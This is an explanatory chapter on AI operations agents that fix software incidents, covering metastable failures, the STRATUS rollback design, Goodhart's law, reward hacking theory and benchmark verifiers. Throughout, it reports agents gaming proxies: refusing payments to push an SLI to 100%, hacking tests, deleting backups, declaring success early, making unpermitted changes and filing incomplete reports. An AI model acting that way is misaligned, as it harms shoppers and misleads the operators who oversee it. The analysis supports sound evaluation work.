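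The checkout's carefully defined SLI could still miss a gray failure. Suppose a release breaks the "Pay" button in some browsers. Those shoppers' requests never reach the load balancer, the other requests succeed quickly, and `checkout_latency` returns HEALTHY. If the agent's own change had caused this, the agent would conclude that the change was safe. A drop in completed orders per minute would be a better warning.

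### When the trigger has gone and the failure remains

Removing the original cause of an incident doesn't always end the incident. Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues give a general account of such cases in *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (2021). In a metastable failure, a temporary event such as a burst of traffic pushes a vulnerable system into a degraded state, and a feedback loop keeps it there after the event ends.

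A common example is a retry storm. Suppose the shop's payment service can process 20 calls a second and normally receives 12. The checkout waits one second for an answer and then tries again, up to three times. A brief slowdown makes every call time out, so each order produces four calls and the load rises to 48 a second. When the slowdown ends, the service can again process 20 calls a second, but 48 are arriving. The queue grows until the checkout has stopped waiting for each call by the time the service reaches it, so the retries continue and the load stays at 48.

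In this simplified model, the healthy state can last as long as

normal load < capacity

and the degraded state can last as long as

normal load × attempts per order > capacity

With 12 orders a second, both conditions hold, since 12 < 20 and 48 > 20. The same service with the same traffic can therefore be healthy or failing, depending on what happened earlier. An agent that finds the original slowdown and confirms it is over has diagnosed the trigger correctly, but the shop still can't take payments.

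A restart doesn't help much. It empties the queue, but 48 calls a second are still arriving, so more than 20 are waiting within a second and new calls begin to time out again. Turning off retries works because the load falls to 12 calls a second, but the verdict doesn't improve immediately. If 2,400 calls are waiting, the queue shrinks by only 8 a second and takes five minutes to clear, and nearly every new call still times out during that time. An agent that judged this correct fix after one minute would probably undo it.

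The order in which the payment service handles calls also matters. According to *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (2026), metastable failures emerge when poor scheduling favours the fault over interactions that would stabilise the system. The payment service takes the oldest call first, which the checkout has already abandoned. If it took the newest first, some calls would succeed, those orders would stop producing retries, and the storm would die down.

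Bronson and colleagues, quoted in Brooker (2021), treat the feedback loop rather than the trigger as the root cause, because many triggers can lead to the same degraded state. For an agent, the incident therefore isn't over when the payment service looks healthy again. If the agent turns retries back on with the old settings, the next slowdown can start another retry storm. It should first reduce the number of attempts or add capacity until the degraded state can't sustain itself. With one retry instead of three, the load peaks at 24 calls a second, which exceeds a capacity of 20 but not 25.

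Metastable failures are rare but can cause major outages. *Analyzing metastable failures* (2025), written by employees of a large cloud company, reports that ordinary safeguards prevent or mitigate the vast majority of failures in the public cloud. In *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, Huang, Magnusson and colleagues attribute at least 4 of 15 major AWS outages in a decade to metastable failures. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) notes that health checks often use the same request-and-response pattern in which retry storms occur. Health checks may therefore be unreliable during such an outage. SREGym includes metastable failures, and none of the agents tested on it identified both of the interacting causes.

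### STRATUS: undoing whatever makes things worse

An agent that can't be sure a fix will work can at least try not to leave the system worse off. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built around this idea. One agent detects a failure, one diagnoses it, one mitigates it, and one undoes unsuccessful mitigations. Only the last two may change the system being repaired.

STRATUS's safety property, which the paper calls transactional no-regression, depends on a number for how bad the system's state s is:

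μ(s) = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × violated service-level agreements + w₃ × unhealthy machines

The weights are positive, and μ is infinite if the whole system is down. The mitigation agent groups its commands into transactions of at most 20 and follows these steps:

```
function try_mitigation(commands):
    before = current state
    run the commands
    after = current state
    if the system is down or μ(after) > μ(before):
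        restore before
    else:
        keep after
```

No sequence of transactions can leave severity (μ) above its starting value, because a kept transaction doesn't raise it and an undone one returns it to its earlier value. This requires that only one agent makes changes at a time, that undoing restores the earlier state exactly, and that transactions have a limited length.

STRATUS records each change it makes and the previous state of whatever it changed, so that it can undo the changes, starting with the latest. It relies on Kubernetes, a widely used platform for running programs, to return a system to a recorded configuration. STRATUS makes some destructive actions recoverable, for example by moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it, and refuses others.

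STRATUS uses a different check to decide when to stop. The alert must have cleared, users' requests must succeed, and all components must be running. If any of these conditions isn't met, STRATUS can undo its attempt and try again, up to nine times.

Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on two sets of simulated cloud incidents, using GPT-4o, a model from 2024. These are the shares of incidents it mitigated, with and without its main features:

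| Version | AIOpsLab (13 incidents) | ITBench (18 incidents) |
|---|---|---|
| Full STRATUS | 69.2% | 50.0% |
| Retries without undoing | 23.1% | 50.0% |
| No retries | 15.4% | 11.1% |
| Best other agent | 46.2% | 9.2% |

On AIOpsLab, STRATUS solved nine incidents when it could undo failed attempts and three when it could not. The sample is small, and the success rate fell to between 33% and 56% when the researchers made the model's output more random.

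On ITBench, undoing actions made no difference to the success rate. In eight incidents, the injected fault disappeared when STRATUS restarted the failing programs. The researchers acknowledge that restarting may not work for real faults that persist, such as a wrong configuration.

In one of their examples, the final check lasted only nine seconds. A service was running the wrong program, and 115 of 117 test requests failed, although every component appeared to be running. After the fix, all 120 requests succeeded. This change is convincing evidence that the fix did something, but 120 successes are compatible, at 95% confidence, with an error rate of up to 2.5%, which would mean 25,000 failures a day at the checkout.

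Even with a longer check, the property would cover only the state after each transaction, not what users experience during it. In the paper's example, a faulty upgrade raises severity from 15 to 24 and then 30 before STRATUS restores it to 15. The shop's customers would have been affected throughout.

An agent can't always undo an action exactly. *UndoBench* (2026) classes creating a release tag as reversible, an international bank transfer as compensatable (a further action can offset its effects), and an urgent page to an engineer as irreversible. If a shop's agent makes the checkout charge people twice, restoring the old configuration stops further double charges, but the shop still has to refund the earlier ones.

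The rule that only one agent may make changes applies to STRATUS's own agents. If another team's agent or an engineer corrects the same setting while a transaction is running, restoring the previous state could erase that correction.

Most importantly, the proof concerns μ, which is only a proxy for harm. It counts alerts and violations without regard to their size. If the checkout's error rate rises from 2% to 60%, the same alert may be active and the same agreement violated, so μ stays the same and STRATUS keeps the change. An action that replaces slow responses with quick errors could even lower μ if the shop has alerts for latency but not for failed orders. μ can also rise after a correct action. When the agent correctly turns off retries during a retry storm, an alert for the long queue might fire while the queue is still draining, causing STRATUS to undo the fix.

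The researchers worry about side effects that trigger no alert, such as a wrong setting that causes trouble weeks later. They write that without the no-regression property, nothing guarantees that anyone will find and reverse these side effects. But by their definition, a side effect that causes no alert, violation or unhealthy machine leaves μ unchanged, so STRATUS would keep it too.

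## Why does acting on a health measure make it a worse measure?

STRATUS's severity score is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people care about. So are the shop's `checkout_latency` function and the free disk space that led an agent to delete backups. Each describes a system fairly well until somebody uses it to choose actions. The British economist Charles Goodhart described this problem in a 1975 article on monetary policy, writing that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version of Goodhart's law is that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

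### Four ways the connection breaks

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms by which acting on a measure makes it a worse measure. In the paper's basic model, somebody picks a threshold and accepts every system state that scores at or above it. Pass/fail health checks work the same way, so the analysis covers them as well as scores that an agent tries to raise.

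Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. If a measure is the true value plus random error, choosing the best reading partly means choosing the luckiest one. Suppose the shop's agent tries ten settings for five minutes each, none of which makes any difference. On average, 35 of the 3,500 requests in each period are slow, but the best of the ten periods will have only about 26. The agent would report that it had cut slow requests by a quarter. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of agents, suggests it is also the easiest kind of Goodhart effect to correct, because statistical methods can estimate how much of a good reading is luck.

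Extremal Goodhart occurs when an agent pushes a measure beyond the range in which anyone has checked it. Sometimes a simple rule stops being accurate. In the earlier comparison of configurations, going from six copies of the checkout to ten cut the response time from 400 to 250 ms, or 37.5 ms per copy. If that trend had continued, seventeen copies would have responded instantly, but even forty took 240 ms. In other cases the meaning of the measure changes. A drop in processor load from 80% to 40% usually means faster responses, but a load of 2% in the middle of the day probably means that requests aren't reaching the service. *Embedded Agency* describes extremal Goodhart as harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart because the change is abrupt.

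In causal Goodhart, an intervention changes how the measure depends on the goal. Failed payments add lines to the checkout's error log, so a log with few errors normally means that payments are working. An agent can reduce the number of logged errors by fixing payments or by setting the program to log less, but after the second action the log contains no information about payments. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this to a teacher changing students' grades. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) gives an example from programming. Good code tends to come with tests because careful developers write both, but a language model can write passing tests without taking that care.

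Adversarial Goodhart involves a second party with its own aims. One form is the cobra effect, named after a possibly untrue story about colonial India, in which people bred cobras to collect the bounty the authorities paid for dead ones. Suppose the shop scores its agent by how many incidents it resolves. The agent can resolve twelve a day by restarting a leaking checkout every two hours, but only one by fixing the leak, which stops the leak from causing more. The second party can also be a human team. If the team knows the agent first helps the service with the least error budget left, it could set itself a stricter target to get help sooner.

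*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes adversarial Goodhart as unlikely in its experiments because the models were too weak to manipulate a measure deliberately, but warns that later models might be able to. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, cites two 2025 reports of frontier models earning rewards without doing the intended task.

A forum post, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, questions how useful these categories are, objecting that "adversarial" is too broad and that Goodhart's original law doesn't seem to be about noise. The second objection matters in practice for a shop because an agent can reduce noise by collecting more data, but collecting more data from a log the agent has silenced won't help.

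### When is a measure safe to optimise?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when improving a proxy could make the real outcome worse. They compare policies, which are rules for choosing an action in each situation. Let J₁(π) be the average total reward that policy π earns according to the proxy, and J₂(π) the average according to the true goal. The proxy and the goal are a hackable pair if the agent has two policies π and π′ available such that

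J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Switching from π to π′ would then improve the proxy and harm the goal.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which all matter equally to its owner. If the robot is rewarded only for the attic and the bedroom, the reward is unhackable, meaning that the robot can't earn more of it by doing something the owner likes less. If the robot is rewarded only for the attic, it earns more by cleaning the attic alone than by cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. As a rough rule, a reward can safely leave things out if together they matter no more than any one thing it includes. `checkout_latency` fails this test badly because it leaves out whether the order succeeded, which matters more to a shopper than 300 ms of latency.

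The main result covers agents that can choose between actions at random, with any probabilities. For them, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the goal does or if one of the two gives every policy the same score. The proof assumes a finite number of situations and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current situation and action. An invented example shows why randomness matters:

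| What the agent does in an incident | Average SLI score | Average value to the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Always rolls back | 100 | 100 |
| Always restarts | 90 | 30 |
| Never acts | 0 | 0 |
| Rolls back half the time and otherwise doesn't act | 50 | 50 |

The SLI ranks the first three policies in the same order as the shop does. But it ranks constant restarts above the half-reliable rollback, while the shop prefers the rollback. Language models often respond differently to the same incident, so a team that compares agents by their average SLI could choose the wrong one.

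If the agent can choose only from a finite list of policies, then every goal has at least one unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the goal. The shop's SLI may not be such a proxy. If it is hackable, then some change of policy would improve the SLI while harming the goal, but the agent may never find that change. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict", and wrote in 2022 that developers could usually avoid reward hacking in practice if they took some care.

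The definition also covers a pass/fail check, which is a reward of 1 or 0. Two actions that both pass are tied, and a tie isn't enough to make the check hackable, but a single case where the worse action passes and the better one fails is enough. When the payment service slowed the checkout, doing nothing failed `checkout_latency` but lost no orders, while a 250 ms timeout passed but caused 50,000 failures a day.

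*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), which analyses how models learn from pass/fail checks, divides passes into genuine and hacked. Only their total affects the reward, so an agent can replace genuine repairs with hacked ones without changing its score. Suppose an agent passes the check in 80 of 100 incidents, 10 of them by hacking, and a later version passes in 90, 18 of them by hacking. The hacked share of passes has risen from 12.5% to 20%, but genuine repairs have also risen, from 70 to 72. Under Skalse and colleagues' definition, this change isn't reward hacking, but it would be if genuine repairs had fallen to 65 while hacked ones rose to 25.

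*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition that is easier to apply. It compares the agent with a reference policy, under which the proxy and the goal must be correlated. The proxy is hackable if

J₂(the best policy according to the proxy) < J₂(the reference policy)

In one of its examples, the proxy is the average speed of traffic, the goal is short commutes, and the reference is typical human driving. For an operations agent, an obvious reference is doing nothing. *SRE-Marathon* makes this comparison by dividing the degradation users experience with the agent by the degradation in a matching run without it. A result above 100% means users would have been better off without the agent.

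### What happens to whatever the measure omits

Under stronger assumptions, harm becomes certain. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes a person who values several attributes of the world and a robot whose objective includes only some of them. The person wants more of every attribute, but resources are limited, so eventually the robot can increase one attribute only by reducing another. It continues until its objective is as high as possible. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the person's total utility then falls below any given level, provided that every sufficiently large change to the world is either impossible or undesirable and that at least one omitted attribute can become bad enough.

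Suppose the shop has 100 processors to divide between the checkout and the fraud check, and the value of each service is 10 times the square root of its number of processors. Each additional processor therefore helps less than the one before. The agent's objective includes only the checkout:

| Processors for the checkout | Processors for the fraud check | Agent's objective | Total value to the shop |
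|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 45 | 134 |
| 50 | 50 | 71 | 141 |
| 80 | 20 | 89 | 134 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

The agent helps at first and then does harm, like the content recommender in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example. A trial that ended at 50 processors would have been a success. The shop's loss stops at a total value of 100, whereas the theorem's unlimited loss requires an omitted attribute that can get far worse. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can locate in advance the point where a proxy fails, and that developers should therefore limit how hard they optimise general-purpose AI. They are concerned about losing control of such systems, but the shop has the same difficulty on a smaller scale because its monitoring doesn't show the last column.

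The theorem assumes an objective that always rewards more and a robot that never stops, so it doesn't cover an agent that gains nothing further once it passes a threshold. If the shop requires a checkout value of 70, the agent can stop at 49 processors, which is almost the best division for the shop as a whole. But how well this protects the shop depends on the threshold. If the shop requires 95, the agent needs 91 processors, and the total value falls to 125, less than before the agent started.

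A threshold also doesn't limit what the agent gives up to reach it. The agent could take 49 processors and switch off the fraud check anyway, since its objective doesn't include fraud. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that if the robot may waste resources, the worst case is so bad that the person should switch it off immediately. An operations agent also has to pass the same check repeatedly as traffic grows and new releases arrive. If it takes a few processors from the fraud check each time, it can reach the state in the last row of the table without ever doing more than the check required.

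How much harm comes from optimising a measure further depends on how often the measure is badly wrong. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimisation is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that which form occurs depends on how likely very large discrepancies between measure and goal are, with a long-tailed distribution of discrepancies favouring the strong form.

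Suppose one in 1,000 possible actions brings the SLI to 100% by turning shoppers away. An agent that considers five actions at random has a 0.5% chance of finding one, and an agent that considers 1,000 has a 63% chance. An agent that stops at the first action that passes is therefore fairly safe when a real repair is easy to find. In a difficult incident it has to consider more actions, so the one that passes is more likely to be one that turns shoppers away.

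*The Verification Horizon* (2026) argues that tests and other verifiers only approximate what developers want, and that a model trained on their results learns to exploit the difference. An agent built on such a model could look for ways around a check, rather than find them only by chance, even if the shop asks only for a pass.

### A rate limit that raises the SLI to 100%

In a busy minute, the checkout receives 1,000 requests and 50 of them fail. All the failures are on the payment route, which handles card payments and receives 100 of the requests. The SLI is 950 / 1,000 = 95%, and the burn rate against the 99.9% target is 50, so an engineer gets a page.

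The agent may limit how many requests each route accepts, and it sets the limit for the payment route so low that the load balancer refuses all 100. Refused requests don't count as valid. The middle column shows a gentler limit, assuming that half of the accepted payments still fail:

| In one minute | No limit | Half of payments refused | All payments refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests received | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
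| Requests refused | 0 | 50 | 100 |
| Valid requests | 1,000 | 950 | 900 |
| Failed requests | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| Completed requests | 950 | 925 | 900 |
| SLI (completed / valid) | 95% | 97.4% | 100% |
| Completed / received | 95% | 92.5% | 90% |

The SLI rises with every payment the agent refuses, while the share of all requests that succeed falls. Half of the shoppers who tried to pay used to succeed, and now none do. The one-hour paging rule stops firing within four minutes because its five-minute window contains fewer and fewer failures.

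The arithmetic works for any weak part of a service. Suppose g of n valid requests succeed, and one route accounts for gᵣ of the successes and nᵣ of the requests. If the agent refuses everything on that route,

new SLI = (g − gᵣ) / (n − nᵣ)

which is higher than g / n whenever gᵣ / nᵣ < g / n. Closing any route that performs worse than average therefore improves the SLI, and the shop loses gᵣ completed requests. A fixed target offers almost no protection here. To reach 99.9%, the agent can let through one payment request a minute, but not two.

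The shop had a good reason for leaving out refused requests. If a reseller's faulty program sends thousands of requests, refusing them is correct and shouldn't use up the error budget. *valid vs total*, an article on SLIs, describes how teams use the definition of "valid" to restrict an SLI to particular requests, resources or types of user. It advises against excluding planned maintenance or hours outside the working day, because people who use the service at those times still get poor service.

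The exclusion did little harm as long as engineers limited only abusive traffic. Once the agent could set the limits, it could also decide which requests counted. This is causal Goodhart, because the SLI rises while payments work no better. The shop's OpenSLO file has a similar flaw, because it treats every response except a server error as good. If its request counts include refusals with the usual status code, 429 ("too many requests"), it also gives 100%.

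### Four things an agent can change

Satisfying a proxy without achieving what it stands for is proxy gaming, which researchers also call reward hacking or specification gaming. An operations agent can do it by changing the system's behaviour, the traffic that counts, the measurement or the target. Most of these changes also have honest uses:

| What the agent changes | One example | Another example | When a similar change is right |
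|---|---|---|---|
| The system's behaviour | It shortens a queue by discarding orders | It returns an empty results page because the search is slow | The discarded orders are duplicates |
| The traffic counted | It refuses requests to a failing route | It labels failing requests as automated tests | The requests really are tests |
| The measurement | It moves the timer from the load balancer into the checkout program | It stops collecting data from a failing copy | The copy no longer serves shoppers |
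| The target | It raises the limit for a fast response from 300 to 500 ms | It lowers the target from 99.9% to 99% | The shop has learned that shoppers don't notice the difference |

The agent that met a 500-line file limit by lengthening the lines belongs in the first row, because it changed the code and not the limit. *The future of software engineering* describes what the agent did as "technically satisfying the rule while violating the principle behind it". Splitting a long file into two sensible modules would also have changed only the code, and would have made it easier to read.

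An agent can game a measurement without falsifying any data. Google Cloud distinguishes what an SLI should measure from how a team measures it. For example, a team can measure how many home page requests load within 100 ms using the server's log, the load balancer, artificial requests from outside or code that runs on the customer's side. All of these methods are legitimate and have trade-offs, but they can give different figures, so an agent that is free to choose can pick the one that makes the service look healthiest.

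Missing data is a separate problem. *Multi-step SWE* protects its grader from tampering and also gives a score of zero if fewer tests run than expected. Otherwise an agent could avoid a failure by preventing the test from running, much as the shop's agent could hide a failing copy by cutting off its data.

The rows can overlap. For example, a rate limit changes both how the system treats shoppers and which requests count. Skalse and colleagues similarly treat tampering with the process that produces a reward as a special case of reward hacking. They call the distinction some researchers draw between tampering and other ways of earning an undeserved reward "somewhat imprecise".

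The rows still help a team decide which permissions to give its agent. Forbidding the agent to edit monitoring settings and SLO files prevents much of the gaming in the last two rows, with little downside. Changes to the system and its traffic require the same permissions as genuine repairs, so the team has to judge how the agent uses them.

### Gaming and honest mitigation

Shedding load means refusing some requests so that a system can serve the rest, and it is sometimes the right thing to do. The feature flags that the retreat's participants wanted for incidents have a similar effect when they turn off a failing feature. An agent that closes the payment route hasn't necessarily gamed anything. Here are three incidents that look the same to the SLI, each starting with 950 completed requests out of 1,000:

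| Why half of payments fail | What the agent does | Completed requests | SLI | Effect on shoppers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new release rejects valid cards | Refuses all payments | 900 | 100% | 50 payments a minute that would have succeeded don't |
| The payment service is overloaded and wastes time on abandoned calls | Accepts 70 payments a minute | 970 | 100% | 20 more payments a minute succeed |
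| Each failed payment charges the shopper but loses the order | Refuses all payments | 900 | 100% | 50 successful payments a minute are lost, but so are 50 wrongful charges |

Only the first incident looks like gaming. Counting completed requests shows that the agent helped in the second, but doesn't distinguish the first from the third. To tell those two apart, someone has to know about the wrongful charges and decide that preventing a wrongful charge is worth losing a sale.

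If the shop told the first agent to bring the SLI above 99.9%, the agent did what it was told. The result is still proxy gaming, because the SLI was supposed to represent shoppers who could buy things, but the shop should correct its definition before it blames the agent. If the instruction was to keep as many orders as possible going through, the agent disobeyed it. A quality attribute scenario for payments can settle in advance whether the agent should close the route. It should if the scenario calls for refusing orders, but not if the scenario calls for saving them.

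The alternatives matter too. In the first incident, the agent could roll back the faulty release and restore all 100 payments. Closing the route for a few minutes might be reasonable if a rollback were risky or slow, but it would be hard to defend as mitigation unless the agent planned to reopen the route afterwards.

The agent's intent is harder to establish. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) distinguishes reward hacking from unearned passes that only reveal a weak check. In one case, an agent wrote all seven requested tests but put them in a new file instead of the existing one, and the verifier accepted them. The benchmark's maintainers treated that as a fault in the verifier. In another case, the agent downloaded the original version of the test file it was supposed to write, and the file's expected values then appeared in the agent's work. The record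 of the agent's actions made that a clear case of hacking.

An operations agent's record can be equally informative. If the agent looked up how the SLI treats refused requests just before it closed the payment route, and never checked whether any payments were succeeding, gaming is the more likely explanation. If it found the payment service overloaded and chose a limit to match the service's capacity, the same kind of change is probably honest. The agent's reasons make no difference to shoppers who can't pay, but knowing those reasons helps the shop decide whether to correct the definition or stop trusting the agent with rate limits.

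An incomplete report from the agent can also make a defensible action harmful. "Availability is back to 100%" would be accurate in all three incidents, but in the third, an engineer who read only that might close the incident and leave the shop unable to take payments overnight. In a useful report, the agent would say that it has turned off payments because failed ones were charging shoppers, that it is refusing about 100 requests a minute, that roughly half of them would have succeeded, and that the SLI doesn't count any of them. The engineer could then reverse the decision if they disagreed with it.

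## How well do agents restore health, and how does the answer depend on the test?

A shop choosing an operations agent will probably look first at published success rates. Each rate depends on the benchmark's verifier, the program that checks whether the agent has restored the system to health. Definitions of health differ considerably between verifiers, so an agent that refused every payment could pass some benchmarks and fail others.

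### Five definitions of a healed system

AIOpsLab and ITBench, both from 2025, break applications running on Kubernetes and let an agent try to repair them. According to Fu and colleagues, a mitigation passes in AIOpsLab if every service is up afterwards, and in ITBench if the alert clears. SREGym, from May 2026, requires the injected fault to be gone and the system to be healthy again. Its verifier checks users' requests as well as the state of the programs.

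Incident-Arena, from October 2026, has two gates. The outcome gate measures successful requests, response times and errors while traffic continues. The safety gate checks that the repair survives a restart or a new trigger, that the agent changed only what the task permits, and that it left protected data intact.

*SRE-Marathon* (September 2026) credits the agent with a repair if it acts on an affected service and the fault's symptoms then disappear and don't return. It separately reports a comparison with a run that had no agent.

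Suppose a new release of the shop's checkout leaks memory, and the checkout slows down again two hours after every restart. This is how the five rules would probably judge four responses, assuming that the alert ignores refused requests:

| Response | AIOpsLab | ITBench | SREGym | Incident-Arena | SRE-Marathon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart the checkout | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
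| Refuse the slow payment requests | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Depends on the symptom it checks |
| Roll back the release and delete the backups | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Roll back the release | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

SRE-Marathon removes each fault itself after four to twelve minutes, so a restart that suppresses the symptoms for two hours passes as if it were a permanent fix. An agent that deleted the backups would also keep its credit for the rollback, because the benchmark reports actions outside the affected services as a separate risk figure.

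A verifier can also be wrong about a particular task. Fu and colleagues guard against this by running a scripted correct repair and an agent that does nothing on each of their tasks. Every correct repair passed and every idle run failed. They found no stated requirement for such checks in the other live benchmarks they compared, including AIOpsLab, ITBench and SREGym. Neither their benchmark nor the others test whether an agent asked to repair a healthy system would leave it alone. AIOpsLab has two problems without a fault, but grades only whether the agent detects a fault.

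### A restart loop on ITBench

Clark and colleagues, citing the paper on STRATUS, report that a loop that only restarts programs can "solve" 8 of 18 ITBench mitigation problems (44%). The full STRATUS system achieved 50.0% on the same number of incidents. Because the loop does no diagnosis, STRATUS's score alone is not enough to conclude that it is good at diagnosing faults.

According to Clark and colleagues, the loop clears the alert without fixing the defect. If so, a verifier that checked for the defect would catch the failure. But in STRATUS's own runs, the injected fault disappeared after a restart in eight incidents. If these are the same eight, a stricter verifier would pass the restarts too, and the benchmark needs faults that survive a restart.

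SREGym mostly injects defects that an engineer could correct, such as a wrong network port. According to the SREGym paper, when a chaos-engineering tool kills programs or drops network traffic, the only real remedy is to stop the tool, and 6 of 36 ITBench scenarios depend on such tools. Agents can also find and switch off the fault injectors in AIOpsLab and ITBench, so SREGym hides its own.

Restarting can still be useful. Chen and colleagues argue that an agent can often mitigate a failure without knowing its root cause, by moving work to another machine, rebooting a program or reverting a recent change. A shop would want its agent to try these things while shoppers are waiting. The ITBench result is a problem only if readers take "mitigated" to mean "repaired".

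### Success after a wrong diagnosis

SREGym contains 90 problems. Clark and colleagues tested STRATUS and two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, with three runs per problem. They did this once in a quiet system and once with random disturbances. Each agent first submitted a diagnosis and later declared its mitigation finished, and the benchmark graded the two separately. The first three columns of figures are from the quiet system:

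| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis | Successful mitigation | Both | Successful mitigation with disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRATUS, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% | 78.5% | 54.8% | 61.1% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% | 75.6% | 60.7% | 76.3% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 63.7% | 53.3% | 61.9% |
| STRATUS, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 40.4% | 27.4% | 41.9% |

STRATUS with Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores highest on mitigation in a quiet system, but Claude Code scores highest in every other column. A team that expects a noisy production system would therefore choose Claude Code, even though STRATUS has the highest single figure.

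STRATUS with Sonnet healed the system in 212 of 270 quiet runs, including 64 in which its diagnosis was wrong. Depending on the configuration, agents healed 22% to 62% of the systems they had misdiagnosed. Clark and colleagues saw that agents sometimes matched a familiar symptom to an action that happened to work, and in other runs noticed that the failure persisted, formed a new hypothesis and tried again. STRATUS with Sonnet made 3.82 attempts on average after a wrong diagnosis and 1.88 after a correct one, so in some of the 64 runs, the agent may well have understood the fault by the end.

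Thirteen problems use kinds of failure that the older benchmarks lack, such as disk errors and metastable failures. Judged by mitigation alone, these look no harder than 34 problems taken from AIOpsLab and ITBench, since Claude Code healed 74.4% of the new problems and 71.6% of the old ones. But it correctly diagnosed only 38.5% of the new problems, compared with 74.5% of the old ones, and it did both for 28.2%, compared with 60.8%.

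The metastable problems combine a bad application setting, such as one that causes excessive retries, with a limit on processor time or memory that causes no errors by itself. The intended remedy is to remove the limit and restart the application. Some agents corrected only the setting and restarted the application, and the system recovered. If the limit was still there, the system was healthy but as vulnerable as before. In another run, the agent never looked at the faulty memory-management setting. It blamed a network rule that didn't exist and proposed changing it.

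When the disk had errors, agents blamed the application for handling errors badly or the users for sending too much traffic. No agent in the published case study suggested examining the disk. An operations agent that can only see and change the application might never find such a fault, so the shop would need a rule for when the agent should stop and call a person.

A diagnosis is free text, so a language model grades it by answering nine yes-or-no questions. They cover whether the agent found the right component, described the fault correctly and got its extent right. A diagnosis passes with at least seven points. On a sample of 100 diagnoses, the judge agreed with a human expert on 95. Researchers usually correct such figures for agreement by chance with Cohen's kappa:

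κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance alone would produce agreement on about half of this sample, so κ = (0.95 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.90. The result is more reassuring about this judge than about model judges in general. Two other models agreed with the expert on only 85 and 88 diagnoses, and with each other on 97. They must therefore have shared 12 mistakes, which a vote between them would not have corrected. The mitigation scores don't depend on any of these judges, because a program checks the state of the system.

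### A correct diagnosis and an invalid repair

An agent can also understand the fault but choose the wrong action. In *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?*, Qi, Luan and colleagues (2026) used a benchmark called R2Act to measure how often this happens. R2Act contains 302 incidents recorded in Online Boutique, a demonstration shop. The method under test receives the logs, metrics and system events, and must select a recovery action from the operations and targets it is given.

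The strongest language-model methods named the faulty service in 91.4% to 99.7% of incidents but chose a valid action in only 36.8% to 60.3%. Even when a method identified both the service and the type of fault, it chose an invalid action 39.5% to 62.0% of the time. For example, a method might restart a service that can't look up another service's address, even though restarting it doesn't fix the lookup. The errors were concentrated in lookup, web-request and memory faults, where the right action depends on more than which service is affected.

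R2Act bases its list of valid actions on how the researchers injected the fault. SREGym's results suggest that some actions outside such a list would still restore the service. Qi and colleagues carried out one method's choices on a live system, and 146 of 302 were both on the list and effective, but we can't tell from that count how many other choices would have worked. The share of invalid actions is therefore good evidence that methods choose actions unsuited to the fault, but it probably overstates how often users would have seen no improvement.

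DBA-Bench is a set of 106 database incidents. Fu and colleagues cite its finding that database administrators safely repaired 93.4% of them, while the best automated method safely repaired 17.9%. Since people could repair nearly all of the incidents, impossible tasks can't explain the method's low score.

### Healthy indicators and an unsound repair

Incident-Arena is the best source on how much a verdict depends on the verifier, because it applied both of its gates to the same runs. It has 20 tasks, thirteen of them in a messaging service modelled on Slack, six in business software and one in an online shop. Fu and colleagues ran ten models at every available level of reasoning effort, three times per task, for 3,000 runs in all:

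| | Safety gate passed | Safety gate failed |
|---|---|---|
| **Outcome gate passed** | 1,139 | 990 |
| **Outcome gate failed** | 246 | 625 |

The success rate is 38% with both gates, but would have been 71% with the outcome gate alone. The difference can be much larger for a single task. In one task, messages failed because of two faults, one of them in the database connection pool. All 150 runs ended with healthy indicators, but only 15 passed the safety gate.

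The 990 runs aren't all harmful repairs. Each task permits only certain changes, so an agent can fail with a change that a real team might have accepted. But many of these runs did leave the system in a dangerous condition. Here are the causes of failure, with examples from the shop. A run can appear in several rows:

| Cause of failure | Failed runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An injected fault, or damage it had done, remained | 809 | The agent rolls back the release but leaves duplicate orders in the database |
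| The repair didn't last | 782 | A restart brings back the old timeout |
| The agent declared success too early | 756 | The queue of payments is still full |
| The agent changed something it wasn't permitted to | 448 | It relaxes a database safeguard to speed up the checkout |
| The agent never declared that it had finished | 317 | It is still investigating when the hour ends |

These counts come from an analysis of 1,948 failures, but the two gates imply 1,861, so the proportions are only approximate. The best pass rate is also uncertain, because the paper gives it as 64.3% in the abstract and as 65% and 60.0% elsewhere. GPT-6 Astra had the highest average pass rate across all effort levels, at 59.0%.

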